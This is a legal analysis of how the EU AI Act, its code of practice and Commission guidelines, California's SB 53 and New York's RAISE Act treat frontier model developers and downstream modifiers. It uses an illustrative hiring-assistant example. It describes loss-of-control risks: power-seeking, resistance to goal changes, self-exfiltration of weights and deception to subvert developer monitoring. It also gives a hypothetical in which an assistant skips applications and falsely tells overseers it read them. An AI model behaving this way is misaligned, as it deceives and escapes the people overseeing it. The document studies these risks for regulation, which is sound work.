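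**Decision.** A sets its own criteria for acceptable risk and must justify them. For the specified risks, these must include measurable tiers based on capabilities, and A may add propensities or other metrics. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached. A also needs a safety margin, for instance because users may get around its safeguards. If the risks are not acceptable, A may not proceed with developing, releasing or using the model until it has made them acceptable, which can mean restricting or recalling the model.

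A therefore breaches its commitment if it goes ahead without showing that the risk from a model's bad tendency is acceptable. The tendency alone is not a breach. Findings about propensities can thus stop a release, but A sets the criteria for acceptable risk, and the AI Office would have to argue that those criteria were unjustified.

**Mitigation.** A then applies safety measures, covered later in this section, and security measures to stop anyone from stealing the weights. It repeats the assessment afterwards.

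The provider normally gives the AI Office a Model Report by the time it releases a model. The report describes the model's propensities and how the provider intends it to operate. This includes the principles the model should follow, how it should rank them against instructions, the topics it should refuse, and its system prompt. The report also contains all relevant evaluation results, with at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and compares the risks with and without safeguards. The provider must update the report if something materially undermines its case for release. It normally updates the reports for its most capable models at least every six months.

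Serious incidents have shorter deadlines. A has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, property or the environment or for an infringement of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Each period starts when A learns that its model was involved.

The code also requires A to assign four responsibilities within its organisation: overseeing the management of systemic risk, managing the risks themselves, supporting and monitoring that work, and providing assurance that it is adequate. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a legal study, focuses on how to allocate these roles because it finds that this most needs clarification. One way to comply is to give the monitoring role to an executive who does not also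 run research or product development. An executive who did both might have to report a dangerous tendency that would delay their own product.

### The lists of propensities and other risk sources

An appendix lists 14 capabilities, 10 propensities and 13 other factors that A has to treat as potential sources of systemic risk. None of the lists is exhaustive. These are the propensities:

- misalignment with human intent
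- misalignment with human values, such as disregard for fundamental rights
- a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways, for example to manipulate or deceive
- a tendency to "hallucinate", produce misinformation or obscure sources
- discriminatory bias
- unreliable performance
- "lawlessness", meaning that the model acts without reasonable regard to the legal duties of people in a similar position, or to the legally protected interests of those it affects
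- "goal-pursuing", harmful resistance to changes in its goals, or "power-seeking"
- "colluding" with other AI models or systems
- poor coordination or conflict with other AI models or systems

The list mixes everyday faults with more speculative ones. Developers have measured hallucination for years, but it is harder to define a test for power-seeking that everyone would accept. Some entries can also conflict. If B instructs the assistant to favour recent graduates and it obeys, it follows human intent but may disregard the rights of older applicants. If it refuses, it may respect those rights but fails to follow B's intent. The code does not rank intent and values. It requires A to state its own ranking in the Model Report, so A partly sets the standard by which others can judge the model's tendencies.

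Lawlessness is the most unusual entry because the standard for the model is a person's duties. In the hiring example, the natural comparison is with a human recruiter, who is not allowed to reject applicants because of their age, even if the client wants that.

The other 13 factors concern the model's configuration, properties and surroundings. The code doesn't assign them to anyone, but in the hiring example, control over them is divided roughly as follows:

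| Factor | Who mainly controls it |
|---|---|
| Release strategy, infrastructure security, protection of the weights against theft | A |
| How easily someone can remove the model's guardrails, how explainable the model is | A, through training and design |
| Access to tools, computing power or physical systems | B |
| Capacity to run fast and at high volume | A and B |
| Level of human oversight | B designs it, C carries it out |
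| Interactions with other AI models or systems | B and C |
| Use that does not suit the model's capabilities or propensities | B and C |
| Number of business users and end users | A and B, through sales |
| Balance between attackers and defenders, fragility of the affected environment | None of them |

A has to consider all of these, although it controls fewer than half. A recital limits the chapter to providers of models, as opposed to systems. But it adds that their assessments should include reasonably foreseeable system architecture, surrounding software and computing resources, because these affect what the model does and how well its safeguards work.

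### Loss of control as a legal category

The code describes loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". It may arise from deception, power-seeking, misalignment with human intent or values, or a model's resistance to having its goals changed. The code also mentions self-replication, self-improvement, a model's ability to reason about itself, and the autonomous creation or improvement of other AI.

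Because this is one of the four specified risks, A cannot dismiss it as far-fetched. A has to account for it when writing scenarios, evaluating the model, setting tiers and justifying the release. When the Commission announced the start of enforcement, it also included loss of human control among the risks that providers of the most advanced models must address, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026).

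Some of the security duties treat the model as a possible adversary. The code's definition of "insider threats" includes AI models, along with disgruntled employees and spies. A has to isolate its models in sandboxes to reduce the risk that one copies its own weights out of secure storage. If a model did this, A would have to report it within five days as a serious cybersecurity breach.

The tiers fit loss of control less well. Most of its possible causes are propensities, but the tiers must be based on capabilities and include propensities only optionally. Using capabilities makes sense because a model that cannot copy itself to another server will not do so, whatever its tendencies, and because capabilities are usually easier to test. But once the leading models all have the relevant capabilities, tiers based only on capabilities no longer separate the dangerous models from the rest. A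 would then have to justify releasing its model with evidence that the model does not tend to use those capabilities, or with safeguards that would stop it from using them.

"Shut down a model" is also odd wording, because a model can exist in many copies, and people shut down the systems that run it. If A gives B the weights and B runs them on its own servers, A cannot switch off B's copy, but B can. The definition refers only to "humans", so B's ability seems to count. A's assessment of the risk would then depend partly on how B operates its servers.

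### Safeguards outside the weights

Measure 5.1 requires safety mitigations that are appropriate and robust enough to withstand attacks such as jailbreaking (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its restrictions) and hostile fine-tuning. The mitigations must also suit the way the provider releases and distributes the model. The code lists eight kinds of mitigation as examples, only some of which change the model itself.

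| Example of a mitigation | Where it works |
|---|---|
| Cleaning the training data | Weights |
| Fine-tuning the model to refuse certain requests | Weights |
| Monitoring and filtering inputs or outputs | Software around the model |
| Staging access, for example by admitting only vetted API users | Distribution |
| Offering tools that other actors can use to reduce the risks | Downstream systems |
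| Quantitative guarantees about behaviour | Depends on the method |
| Identifiers, protocols and incident monitoring for AI agents | The environment that many systems share |
| Emerging methods, such as preventing a model from subverting other safeguards | Weights, software or both |

A could thus fulfil part of a duty on its model with a system-level safeguard. One could object that this removes the distinction between models and systems. A could train a model with bad tendencies, put a strong filter around it and report an acceptable risk. The same weights might then pass in one product and fail in another, so the code would really be regulating A's system, even though the duty is nominally on the model.

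Sun and colleagues reply that packaging does not change who is a model provider, which seems right about who owes the duty. A cannot escape Article 55 by calling its model and filter a system, and B does not take over A's duties just because A's filter runs outside the weights.

But even with this reply, it is unclear what A has to prove safe. The code's glossary counts fine-tuned versions and versions with different tools or safeguards as versions of one "model". This definition is therefore broader than Sun and colleagues' and includes some of what they would assign to the system.

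This matters when the safeguard is in the product but the problem is in the model. Sun and colleagues describe how Italy's data protection authority banned ChatGPT in 2023 over the personal data used to train the underlying model. OpenAI restored the service after adding disclosure mechanisms, although the model may still have contained the data. A filter can likewise make a product acceptable without removing the model's underlying tendency.

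The code partly protects against this. A has to report the model's risks after testers have tried to bring out everything it can do, as well as its risks with safeguards in place. Outside evaluators normally get access to the version with the fewest safeguards. A must also consider how the model is distributed, so it can't rely on a filter that its customers will never use. A's filter covers every request B sends through A's API, but if A gives B the weights, B can run the model without that filter, so A needs safeguards that still work after the transfer.

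The objection is partly right, because a finding of acceptable risk under the code applies to the weights together with particular safeguards and a particular way of distributing them, not to the weights alone. But it is still clear who bears the duty, and the AI Office can see how the model behaves without those safeguards.

### What A can promise about B's assistant

A can make firm promises about its own actions, such as keeping a filter running on its servers, withdrawing access from customers who break its terms, and correcting the model when it finds a fault. It can also report how the model behaved in tests that imitate hiring software. The code requires evaluations to match the expected context of use, including similar tools, and requires A to take account of planned integrations and known integrations of similar models.

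A cannot promise that B's adapter leaves the model's refusals intact or that B's system prompt treats applicants fairly, and it cannot know how carefully C's staff will read the rankings. The code deals with this mainly by requiring A to explain its assumptions about how others will integrate the model and to list foreseeable conditions under which its case for release would no longer hold. In effect, A states that the risks are acceptable as long as customers use the model in roughly the expected ways.

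Suppose A assumes in its report that a person will review every consequential decision, and B then lets the assistant reject applicants on its own. One such product would hardly change A's assessment of systemic risk, but a thousand might, and A would then have to update the report. A might not find out about these products. A has to describe how its model is integrated into systems only "insofar as the Signatory is aware of such information". It also has to monitor the model after release, but for other companies' products it can choose its methods, such as collecting user feedback or analysing logs. A recital recommends agreements with downstream companies to share information but does not oblige B to sign one.

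A similarly depends on others when it reports incidents. If the assistant unlawfully discriminated against thousands of applicants, A might have to report this within fifteen days of learning that its model was involved. It would later have to supply an analysis of the causes, including the inputs that led to the harmful outputs. If B runs the assistant on its own servers, B and C hold the logs containing those inputs.

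B also has some leverage over A. Gao (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, reports that the Commission has opened a complaints channel for downstream providers. B can use this channel if it believes A has breached Articles 53 to 55, for example by supplying poor documentation.

### Whether B has a similar duty

B has no comparable general duty about propensities. The safety chapter does not cover providers of systems, and B's fine-tuning is far too small to bring B under Article 55. From December 2027, the rules for high-risk systems will set more specific requirements on some of the same subjects, such as bias and reliability. The Act already prohibits certain manipulative systems. No rule for B mentions power-seeking, collusion or resistance to changes in goals, although B's general duty to manage risks could cover them if they foreseeably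 threatened applicants' rights.

Part of this difference is sensible. A loss of control is unlikely to begin in a hiring assistant, and thousands of small firms would waste effort repeating tests that A can run once. The weakness is that propensities can change after A has tested them. The code states that further training or access to additional tools may alter a model's propensities, and it makes such changes grounds for updating the Model Report. In the hiring example, A has the duty to update the report even though B makes the changes.

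Suppose B gives the assistant a memory and rewards it during fine-tuning for processing applications quickly. The assistant starts skipping long applications and telling C's staff that it has read them. A has never tested this version and may not know it exists. B's future duties on accuracy would cover the bad rankings, but B would have no explicit duty to test whether the assistant deceives the people who are supposed to oversee it.

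## Changing someone else's model: when EU law sees a new model or a new system

The AI Act does not settle whether B takes over some of A's duties as a model provider by fine-tuning A's model, as Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) points out. Recital 97 mentions that developers can turn a model into a new one by modifying or fine-tuning it, but no article explains when that has happened or who is then responsible for the result. The Act does have explicit rules on this for systems, and they use a very different test.

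### The one-third rule

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) are meant to fill the gap for models. In the Commission's view, a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicator of such a change is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

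The threshold for A's model is a third of 3×10^26 FLOP, or 10^26 FLOP. B used 10^22 FLOP, one ten-thousandth of that. B's fine-tuning would be below the threshold for almost any general-purpose model, because even a model that only just reaches the 10^23 FLOP indicator has a threshold of about 3.3×10^22 FLOP.

If B neither knows nor can estimate how much compute A used, the Commission substitutes a fixed figure. The threshold is then a third of 10^25 FLOP (about 3.3×10^24) if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 FLOP (about 3.3×10^22) for other general-purpose models. B's compute is below both thresholds, but the substitution can change the outcome for larger modifications.

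| Modification | Original training compute (FLOP) | Compute for the modification | Threshold | Model provider by the indicator? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B fine-tunes A's model for hiring | 3×10^26 | 10^22 | 10^26 | No |
| Another firm retrains A's model heavily | 3×10^26 | 5×10^25 | 10^26 | No |
| The same firm cannot find out or estimate A's compute | Unknown | 5×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 | Yes |
| Firm D retrains a smaller open model on medical texts | 3×10^24 | 1.2×10^24 | 10^24 | Yes |

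Oddly, the heavy retraining makes the firm a provider only if A keeps its training compute secret. The second row is also strange because the firm can use 5×10^25 FLOP to modify A's model and have no obligations as a model provider, while a firm that trained its own model from scratch with that much compute would be at five times the threshold for presuming systemic risk. The Commission chose a relative threshold to treat large and small models equally, since the same fine-tuning data require more compute on a larger model. This makes the threshold very high for models at the frontier.

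D's estimated share of 40% is over the threshold, but not by much. The Commission accepts compute estimates that are accurate to within 30%, so D's true share could be from 28% to 52%.

As a model provider, D has duties under Article 53 only for its own changes. It has to document the modification, adopt a copyright policy for the data it added and publish a summary of those data. It also needs an authorised representative in the EU if it is based elsewhere. If D had become a provider by modifying a model with systemic risk, like A's, the Commission would presume that the modified model also has systemic risk. D would then have to notify the Commission and take on the duties of Article 55, which the guidelines do not limit to the modification.

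The Commission admits that few modifications meet the criterion today and calls it mainly forward-looking. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, could change that. Hacker and Holweg report in *The regulation of fine-tuning* that training after the pre-training stage may have taken 40% of the total compute for OpenAI's o1 model. That would be two-thirds of the compute used for pre-training, so an outside firm that used the same proportion to modify someone else's model would become its provider.

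### Later versions from the same developer

A also keeps changing its model. The European Commission counts all of A's versions as a single model if they descend from the same large pre-training run, which gives a model its general capabilities, regardless of how much compute A adds later or when it releases them. If A used another 2×10^26 FLOP on an update, it would legally still have the same model, but an outside firm that did the same work would become the provider of a modified one. The draft guidelines had applied the one-third threshold to original developers too, but Orrick notes that the final version applies it only to downstream firms.

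This life-cycle rule is useful because it requires A to keep its documentation current and assess systemic risks for as long as the model exists. But a model's legal identity does not reliably show which version A tested, because a result from mid-2025 can stay in the file after A has changed the weights several times. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which deals with fine-tuned models, warns that one checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) does not describe the next version. The guidelines set no age at which a test result expires, but they call for continuous assessment, which may combine ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. B would be wise to ask A which checkpoint it tested, when, and whether B's software still uses that checkpoint.

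The rule also extends the transitional period to later versions of models released before August 2025, because the Commission applies the August 2027 deadline to such a model's whole life cycle. A version released in late 2026 could therefore qualify if it came from the same pre-training run as a model that was on the market in July 2025.

It is sometimes unclear who counts as the modifier. B might fine-tune A's model by uploading its job applications to a service that A runs, without ever holding the weights. The Commission wants to judge such cases individually and says that control over the weights may be an important factor. If it attributed the change to A, B's version would fall within the life cycle of A's model, and A would have to cover it in its continuous risk assessment. That would be a considerable burden for a developer with thousands of such customers.

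### When a changed system becomes a new one

Under Article 3(23) of the AI Act, a change to a high-risk system already on the market or in service is a substantial modification if it meets two conditions. The provider must not have foreseen or planned the change in the initial conformity assessment, and the change must either affect compliance with the high-risk requirements or alter the intended purpose that the provider assessed. Under Recital 128, the modified system counts as a new system and needs a new conformity assessment. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) compares this with other EU product laws. Under the Machinery Regulation, the test is whether an unplanned change creates a new hazard or increases a risk, while the Cyber Resilience Act has nearly the same tests of compliance and intended purpose as the AI Act.

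Article 25 determines who is responsible afterwards. Another company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name or trademark on the system, or if it substantially modifies the system and the system remains high-risk. It also becomes the provider if it changes the intended purpose of an AI system that was not high-risk so that the system becomes high-risk. Oxford Law Blogs (2024) gives recruitment as an example of such a purpose. According to Hacker and Holweg, an HR department that uses ChatGPT for the initial screening of a few candidates immediately makes its company a provider, even if staff check the results by hand.

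These are the likely outcomes for some changes in the hiring example, once the high-risk rules apply in December 2027:

| Change | Effect on model duties | Effect on system duties |
|---|---|---|
| B fine-tunes A's model before launch | None for B | B covers it in the first conformity assessment |
| B switches to a newer model after launch | None for B | B needs a new assessment if it had not planned the switch and compliance is affected |
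| C lets the assistant reject applicants without human review, against B's instructions | None | C becomes the provider, because the intended purpose has changed |
| C sells the assistant to other employers under its own name | None | C becomes the provider |
| C screens applicants with A's general chatbot | None | C becomes the provider of a high-risk system |

C can therefore take on all the duties of a provider without using any training compute. *Update Opacity* (2026) lists a move from "decision support" to "automated decision" among the changes of intended purpose that require a new assessment. When C becomes the provider, B, as the initial provider, must still tell C about known limitations and failure modes where relevant, as *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* explains.

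CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that the intended purpose of general-purpose and agentic systems can be harder to discern, which also makes it harder to tell when someone has changed it. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) predicts that some deployers will choose their methods with the law in mind. They might steer a system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that they have not substantially modified it, even if the effect is the same. This argument looks weak on the wording of Article 3(23), because the definition refers to compliance and purpose and does not mention the method. But a regulator may find a new prompt harder to notice than new weights.

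The life-cycle rule for models and the rule for systems can treat the same update differently. Suppose A, a model provider, replaces the version behind its API. A still has the same model under the life-cycle rule, but the update may change the rankings from B's system so much that the accuracy figures in B's instructions are wrong. Article 3(23) makes no exception for changes that come from a supplier, so B could need a new conformity assessment because of A's update. B can protect itself by buying access to a fixed version or by planning for updates in its first assessment.

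Article 43(4) exempts changes to systems that continue to learn if the provider determined those changes in advance and documented them. The US Food and Drug Administration has a similar arrangement for medical devices. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* describes how the agency can authorise a change plan together with a device, so that retraining under the plan's protocol and acceptance criteria needs no new marketing submission. The paper suggests that B's declared accuracy should likewise describe the training recipe, not just one checkpoint it produced. To promise more than that, B would need to know in advance how far a given amount of fine-tuning can shift behaviour. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, know of no technique that can set such bounds and doubt that one will appear soon.

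The behaviour of an assistant with memory can also drift without retraining. Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that stored notes change only the model's input, so the model stays the same, although the system may have adapted. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) treats behavioural change from continuous learning as a possible substantial modification if the provider did not foresee and test it. The provider also has to be able to detect the change. Unless B can replay the assistant's memory updates and tool choices, it cannot tell a real change from the language model's ordinary randomness.

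### What compute misses

The main objection to the one-third rule is that fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour a great deal while using little compute. *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) showed that users could easily modify Llama-2 and GPT-3.5 for harmful purposes, and that fine-tuning can weaken safety training even when users do not intend it. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) documents a change unrelated to refusals, in which fine-tuning cut the rate at which a model recommended urgent medical care from 29.0% to 10.8%.

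*Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) argues that fine-tuning usually adjusts a model's general capabilities without increasing them much, although the effect on narrow tasks can be large. In the paper's examples, developers used less than 10% of the original training compute for fine-tuning. Pacchiardi and colleagues add that giving a model new skills is much harder than removing existing ones.

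So compute may be a fair indicator of changes in a model's capabilities but a bad one for changes in its propensities. B's 10^22 FLOP will not make A's model better at chemistry, but they could easily make it favour young applicants. The Commission's general standard leaves some room for this, because a significant change in systemic risk is enough and a new tendency could cause one. However, the Commission's FAQ presents the one-third figure as the specific condition for becoming a provider, and most firms will probably read it that way.

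How much this matters depends on the product. The system rules will require B to test for accuracy and bias however little compute it used. Hacker and Holweg describe a worse case, in which an organisation fine-tunes a systemic-risk model on hate speech and releases a chatbot that A may never hear about. The chatbot is not a high-risk system, so if the organisation is not a model provider either, it has no duty to evaluate or mitigate the risks it has added.

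### Other ways to recognise a new model

Pacchiardi and colleagues propose measuring the change in behaviour itself. They wrote their study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre, in a series that informed the guidelines, according to the European Commission (2025). Their preferred method scores the original and the modified model on four broad cognitive abilities, such as quantitative and logical reasoning, and adds up the absolute differences:

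d = |difference in ability 1| + … + |difference in ability 4|

If fine-tuning lowered two of the abilities by 0.1 each and left the others unchanged, the distance would be 0.2. The paper favors this sum over the largest single difference because successive changes in the same direction add up. That would help when several firms in a chain each modify a model slightly, which the guidelines do not clearly address.

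The second method compares the two models' answers to individual questions. It uses a score called CAPA, which corrects for the agreement one would expect by chance, given how accurate each model is:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

With an observed agreement of 0.8 and an expected agreement of 0.6, the score is 0.5. A score of 1 means the models always make the same choice with full confidence, and 0 means they agree no more than two independent models would.

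Pacchiardi and colleagues favour the ability scores because general-purpose models are defined by their breadth. For the hiring assistant, their second choice would be more informative. B's version could rank older applicants lower while reasoning exactly as well as A's, in which case the distance in abilities would be close to zero. Paired applications that differ only in the candidate's age could reveal the difference, if they were included in the comparison. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognise that propensities, and therefore risks, can change while capabilities stay the same, but they leave a propensity profile to future work. They also set no threshold for either method, because they consider that a policy decision.

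Hacker and Holweg start by ranking the common kinds of modification from light to heavy: prompts, settings such as the randomness of the output, retrieval from a database, custom chatbots, fine-tuning, and distillation, in which a smaller model learns to imitate a larger one. They then combine the one-third threshold with "consequence scanning", a structured look at what could go wrong. A firm would become a model provider if its modification used a large amount of compute or created a major new risk. In their view, system prompts and retrieval are usually insubstantial, reinforcement learning from feedback is generally substantial, and distillation generally produces a new model.

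This test would require B to examine its old job applications closely. Hacker and Holweg single out fine-tuning data from a source with known, significant bias as a reason for concern, and past hiring decisions may well be such a source. B could then owe the duties of Article 53, though it would owe those of Article 55 only if its changes affected systemic risk. The test catches what the compute indicator misses, but B would carry out the scan itself, and a careless firm will find few risks. For hiring, treating B as a model provider might also add little beyond paperwork, because B will owe duties on bias for its system anyway. The proposal would be more useful for products like the hate-speech chatbot, which no high-risk rule covers.

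Hacker and Holweg's most practical suggestion may be that A test the original model on standard benchmarks, B test the adapted version in the context where it is used, and someone keep a copy of the original. If the assistant marks down older applicants, B could then run the same applications through both versions to see whether the model already did this before B fine-tuned it.

The final guidelines also leave a gap when two firms share the training. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9×10^24 FLOP, just under the 10^25 threshold at which systemic risk is presumed, and another firm adds 2×10^24. The total is 1.1×10^25, but neither firm clearly owes the duties of Article 55, because the original model was below 10^25 and the second firm added 22% of the original compute, less than the one-third threshold for modifiers. The draft guidelines would have covered this case, as Hacker and Holweg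 explain, by making the second firm a provider if its training pushed the combined total over 10^25. The final guidelines contain no such rule in their section on modifiers. The Commission could still rely on its general standard or designate the model, but it would first have to learn of the modification, and a firm below the one-third threshold has no duty under Article 53 to record what it added.

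The Commission has said that it may change its approach as technology and the market evolve, but it does not appear to have done so yet. Its page for the guidelines lists 18 July 2025 as the publication date and shows no revision. Mayer Brown (2026) dates guidelines on general-purpose AI to 18 July 2026, probably a mistake for 2025, since the day and month are identical.

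## California and New York: laws triggered by a model and addressed to its developer

The EU has one set of duties for models and another for systems, whereas the frontier laws of California and New York have a single set, which applies to a company that trains a large enough model. Firm B, which builds on such a model, and Employer C, which uses the product, have no duties under these laws unless they count as developers themselves.

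California's legislature first passed a stricter bill, Senate Bill 1047, in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). The bill would have banned the release of a very large model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it would have required developers to be able to shut such models down completely. Newsom objected that it singled out the largest and most expensive models although smaller, specialised ones might be just as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether an AI system would operate in a high-risk setting.

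Newsom signed the successor, Senate Bill 53, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. SB 53 still applies only to the largest models, so it does little about the first objection except demand less of their developers, who must publish and report but can still decide what to release. An earlier version of the bill, preserved in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025), would have required yearly independent audits from 2030, but the legislature dropped that requirement. Newsom described the final law as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*.

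### Which models and companies SB 53 covers

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the enacted text in a public database of AI laws. Four definitions, each building on the one before, determine who is covered:

- A foundation model is an AI model that learned from broad data, is meant to produce general output, and can adapt to many distinct tasks.
- A frontier model is a foundation model whose training took more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The count includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modifications that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model".
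- A frontier developer is a person or company that has trained a frontier model, or has started to, and has used or intends to use that much computing power to do so.
- A large frontier developer is a frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year.

The training compute of A's model, 3×10^26 FLOP, is three times the threshold. That threshold is ten times the one at which the EU presumes systemic risk, so the developer of a model trained with 5×10^25 FLOP would have extra duties in the EU but not in California. A became a frontier developer as soon as it began the training run, because intending to use enough compute is sufficient. In this example, A also has revenues of several billion dollars, which makes it a large frontier developer.

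The revenue test counts all of a company's revenue, whether or not it comes from AI. A car manufacturer with enough revenue would therefore become a large frontier developer as soon as it trained one frontier model. A new AI laboratory would not qualify if it had raised billions in investment but had no revenue.

SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as a "machine-based system" that infers from its input how to generate outputs that can influence its surroundings, which is almost exactly how the OECD and the EU define an AI *system*. Read literally, this definition would make A's whole chatbot a model, including its filters and tools. But the rest of the law uses the word more narrowly. It defines weights as parameters in a frontier model, and one exception concerns harm from a model "in combination with other software", which only makes sense if the other software isn't part of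 the model. The compute threshold also fits the trained network much better than the product around it. A court would probably adopt the narrow meaning, though a company that relies heavily on a filter could invoke the broad one to argue that the law concerns its filtered product.

Outsiders can have trouble telling whether a model is covered, because SB 53 requires developers to publish a good deal about their models but not how much compute they used to train them.

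### What the developer has to publish and report

The main duties depend on whether the frontier developer is large:

| Subject | Any frontier developer | Large frontier developer |
|---|---|---|
| Safety framework | No duty | Publish it, comply with it and review it every year |
| Transparency report, by the time of release | Basic facts, such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions | The same, plus summaries of the risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators |
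| Internal use | No duty | Send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk, normally every three months |
| Critical safety incidents | Report within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The same |
| Public statements | Make no materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk | The same, and none about compliance with its own framework |
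| Whistleblowers | Do not retaliate against safety staff who report dangers | The same, plus an anonymous internal channel |
| Civil penalty | None | Up to $1 million per violation |

The framework is the law's central requirement. In it, A must describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what mitigations it applies, and how it reviews them before releasing a model or using it extensively inside the company. The framework must also cover outside evaluators, the security of unreleased weights, incident response and internal governance. If A materially changes the framework, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

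SB 53 sets no minimum standard for most of this, but it requires A to follow the framework A has written, and the state can fine A for breaking it. This makes a company's voluntary promises enforceable, but it also rewards vague ones. A prosecutor can check whether A kept a promise to test every model for deception before release, but has little to check if A wrote only that it takes deception seriously.

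The thresholds in the framework concern capabilities. A must assess whether a model *can* do something that poses a catastrophic risk, and its mitigations follow from that assessment. Propensities appear explicitly only in the context of internal use, where A must address the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". The EU code of practice, by contrast, lists ten propensities that A must consider. A could write a much longer framework to satisfy both, but California's law alone does not require it.

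A must publish a transparency report before or when it releases the model, and another for any "substantially modified version". The report can be part of a model card or system card. SB 53 requires A to describe in its own framework how it decides whether a modification is substantial, but has no counterpart to the EU's one-third rule. A can redact the report to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must explain the redactions as far as it can and keep the unredacted text for five years.

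"Deploying" a model means making it available to others, so A can use a new model internally for months without publishing a transparency report. The reports on internal use partly cover that period. A sends them to California's Office of Emergency Services, which keeps them confidential, and they are exempt from the state's public records law. A has to summarise only "any assessment" it has made, so the value of these reports depends on how seriously A assesses its internal models.

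Only California's Attorney General can sue for SB 53's civil penalty, which is at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2% of annual revenue for a company with revenues of $500 million, whereas the EU can fine model providers up to 3% of worldwide turnover. Smaller frontier developers face no civil penalty under SB 53, but their safety staff can sue over retaliation.

The ban on misleading statements may matter more than the fines suggest. It covers A's public statements about catastrophic risk and about how A manages that risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. If its framework allowed it, A could publish test results showing that its model often tries to deceive people and still release the model, but it could not lawfully conceal those results and claim that the risk was negligible.

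### Harm thresholds and the model's own conduct

Most of these duties concern "catastrophic risk", which SB 53 defines by the size of the harm and the kind of conduct. There must be a foreseeable and material risk that the developer's own handling of the model, from development to release, will materially contribute to the harm. A single incident must account for the harm, which must be either more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or over $1 billion in property damage. A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage.

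The incident must also involve a frontier model doing one of three things:

- giving expert-level help with making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carrying out a cyberattack, or acts that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human committed them, without meaningful human oversight
- "evading the control of its frontier developer or user"

The last two concern the model's own conduct. The comparison with human crimes resembles the "lawlessness" entry in the EU code but is much narrower. If B's hiring assistant rejected every applicant over 50, the rejections would break ordinary discrimination law but would not count as a catastrophic risk, because discrimination is not on the list. A model that evaded control by copying itself to an outside server would fall under the definition only if this created a foreseeable risk of mass casualties or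 enormous damage.

SB 53 also defines four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a frontier developer must report. Three require harm to have occurred: theft of or tampering with model weights that leads to death or injury, a catastrophic risk that has materialised, and a loss of control that causes death or injury. The fourth, which requires no harm, occurs when a model "uses deceptive techniques against the frontier developer to subvert the controls or monitoring" in a way that shows a materially increased catastrophic risk, and does so outside "an evaluation designed to elicit this behavior".

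This is SB 53's clearest mention of a propensity. The exception for evaluations is sensible because without it A would have a reason not to test for deception. But it covers only tests designed to bring out that behaviour, so it would not seem to apply if a model deceived A during an ordinary coding test. Whether the exception applies is also a question for the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026.

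A deception is reportable only if the frontier developer is the one deceived. Suppose the hiring assistant tells C's staff that it has read applications it skipped. It has deceived C and perhaps B, but not A, the frontier developer, so A has nothing to report even if it finds out. This makes some sense in a law about catastrophes, but a model's tendency to deceive might appear first in small products like B's.

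The 15-day deadline also starts only when A discovers the incident. SB 53 does not set a minimum level of monitoring, so a developer that looks less closely at its models will have fewer incidents to report.

### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on the condition that lawmakers amend it, and signed the amendments on 27 March 2026, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amendments replaced most of the original text with text from California's law.

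The table compares the New York State Senate's original bill, the *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), with the amended law in its *S. 8828* and with SB 53.

| Subject | New York, 2025 bill | New York, as amended | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier model | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million in compute costs, or distilled from such a model for over $5 million | Over 10^26 operations, later modifications included | Same as New York, as amended |
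| Who owes the main duties | Companies that trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on training such models | Frontier developers with revenues over $500 million | Same as New York, as amended |
| Harm threshold | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | Same as New York, as amended |
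| Limit on release | No release if it would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm | None | None |
| Incident reports | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 for imminent danger to life | 15 days, or 24 hours for imminent danger to life |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million, then $30 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million |

The original cost test used the average market price of cloud computing in the United States at the start of training. A training run of 10^26 operations costs less as chips improve, so the test would have narrowed the law over time. New York dropped the test, which made its threshold easier to apply but also more likely to cover cheaper models in future.

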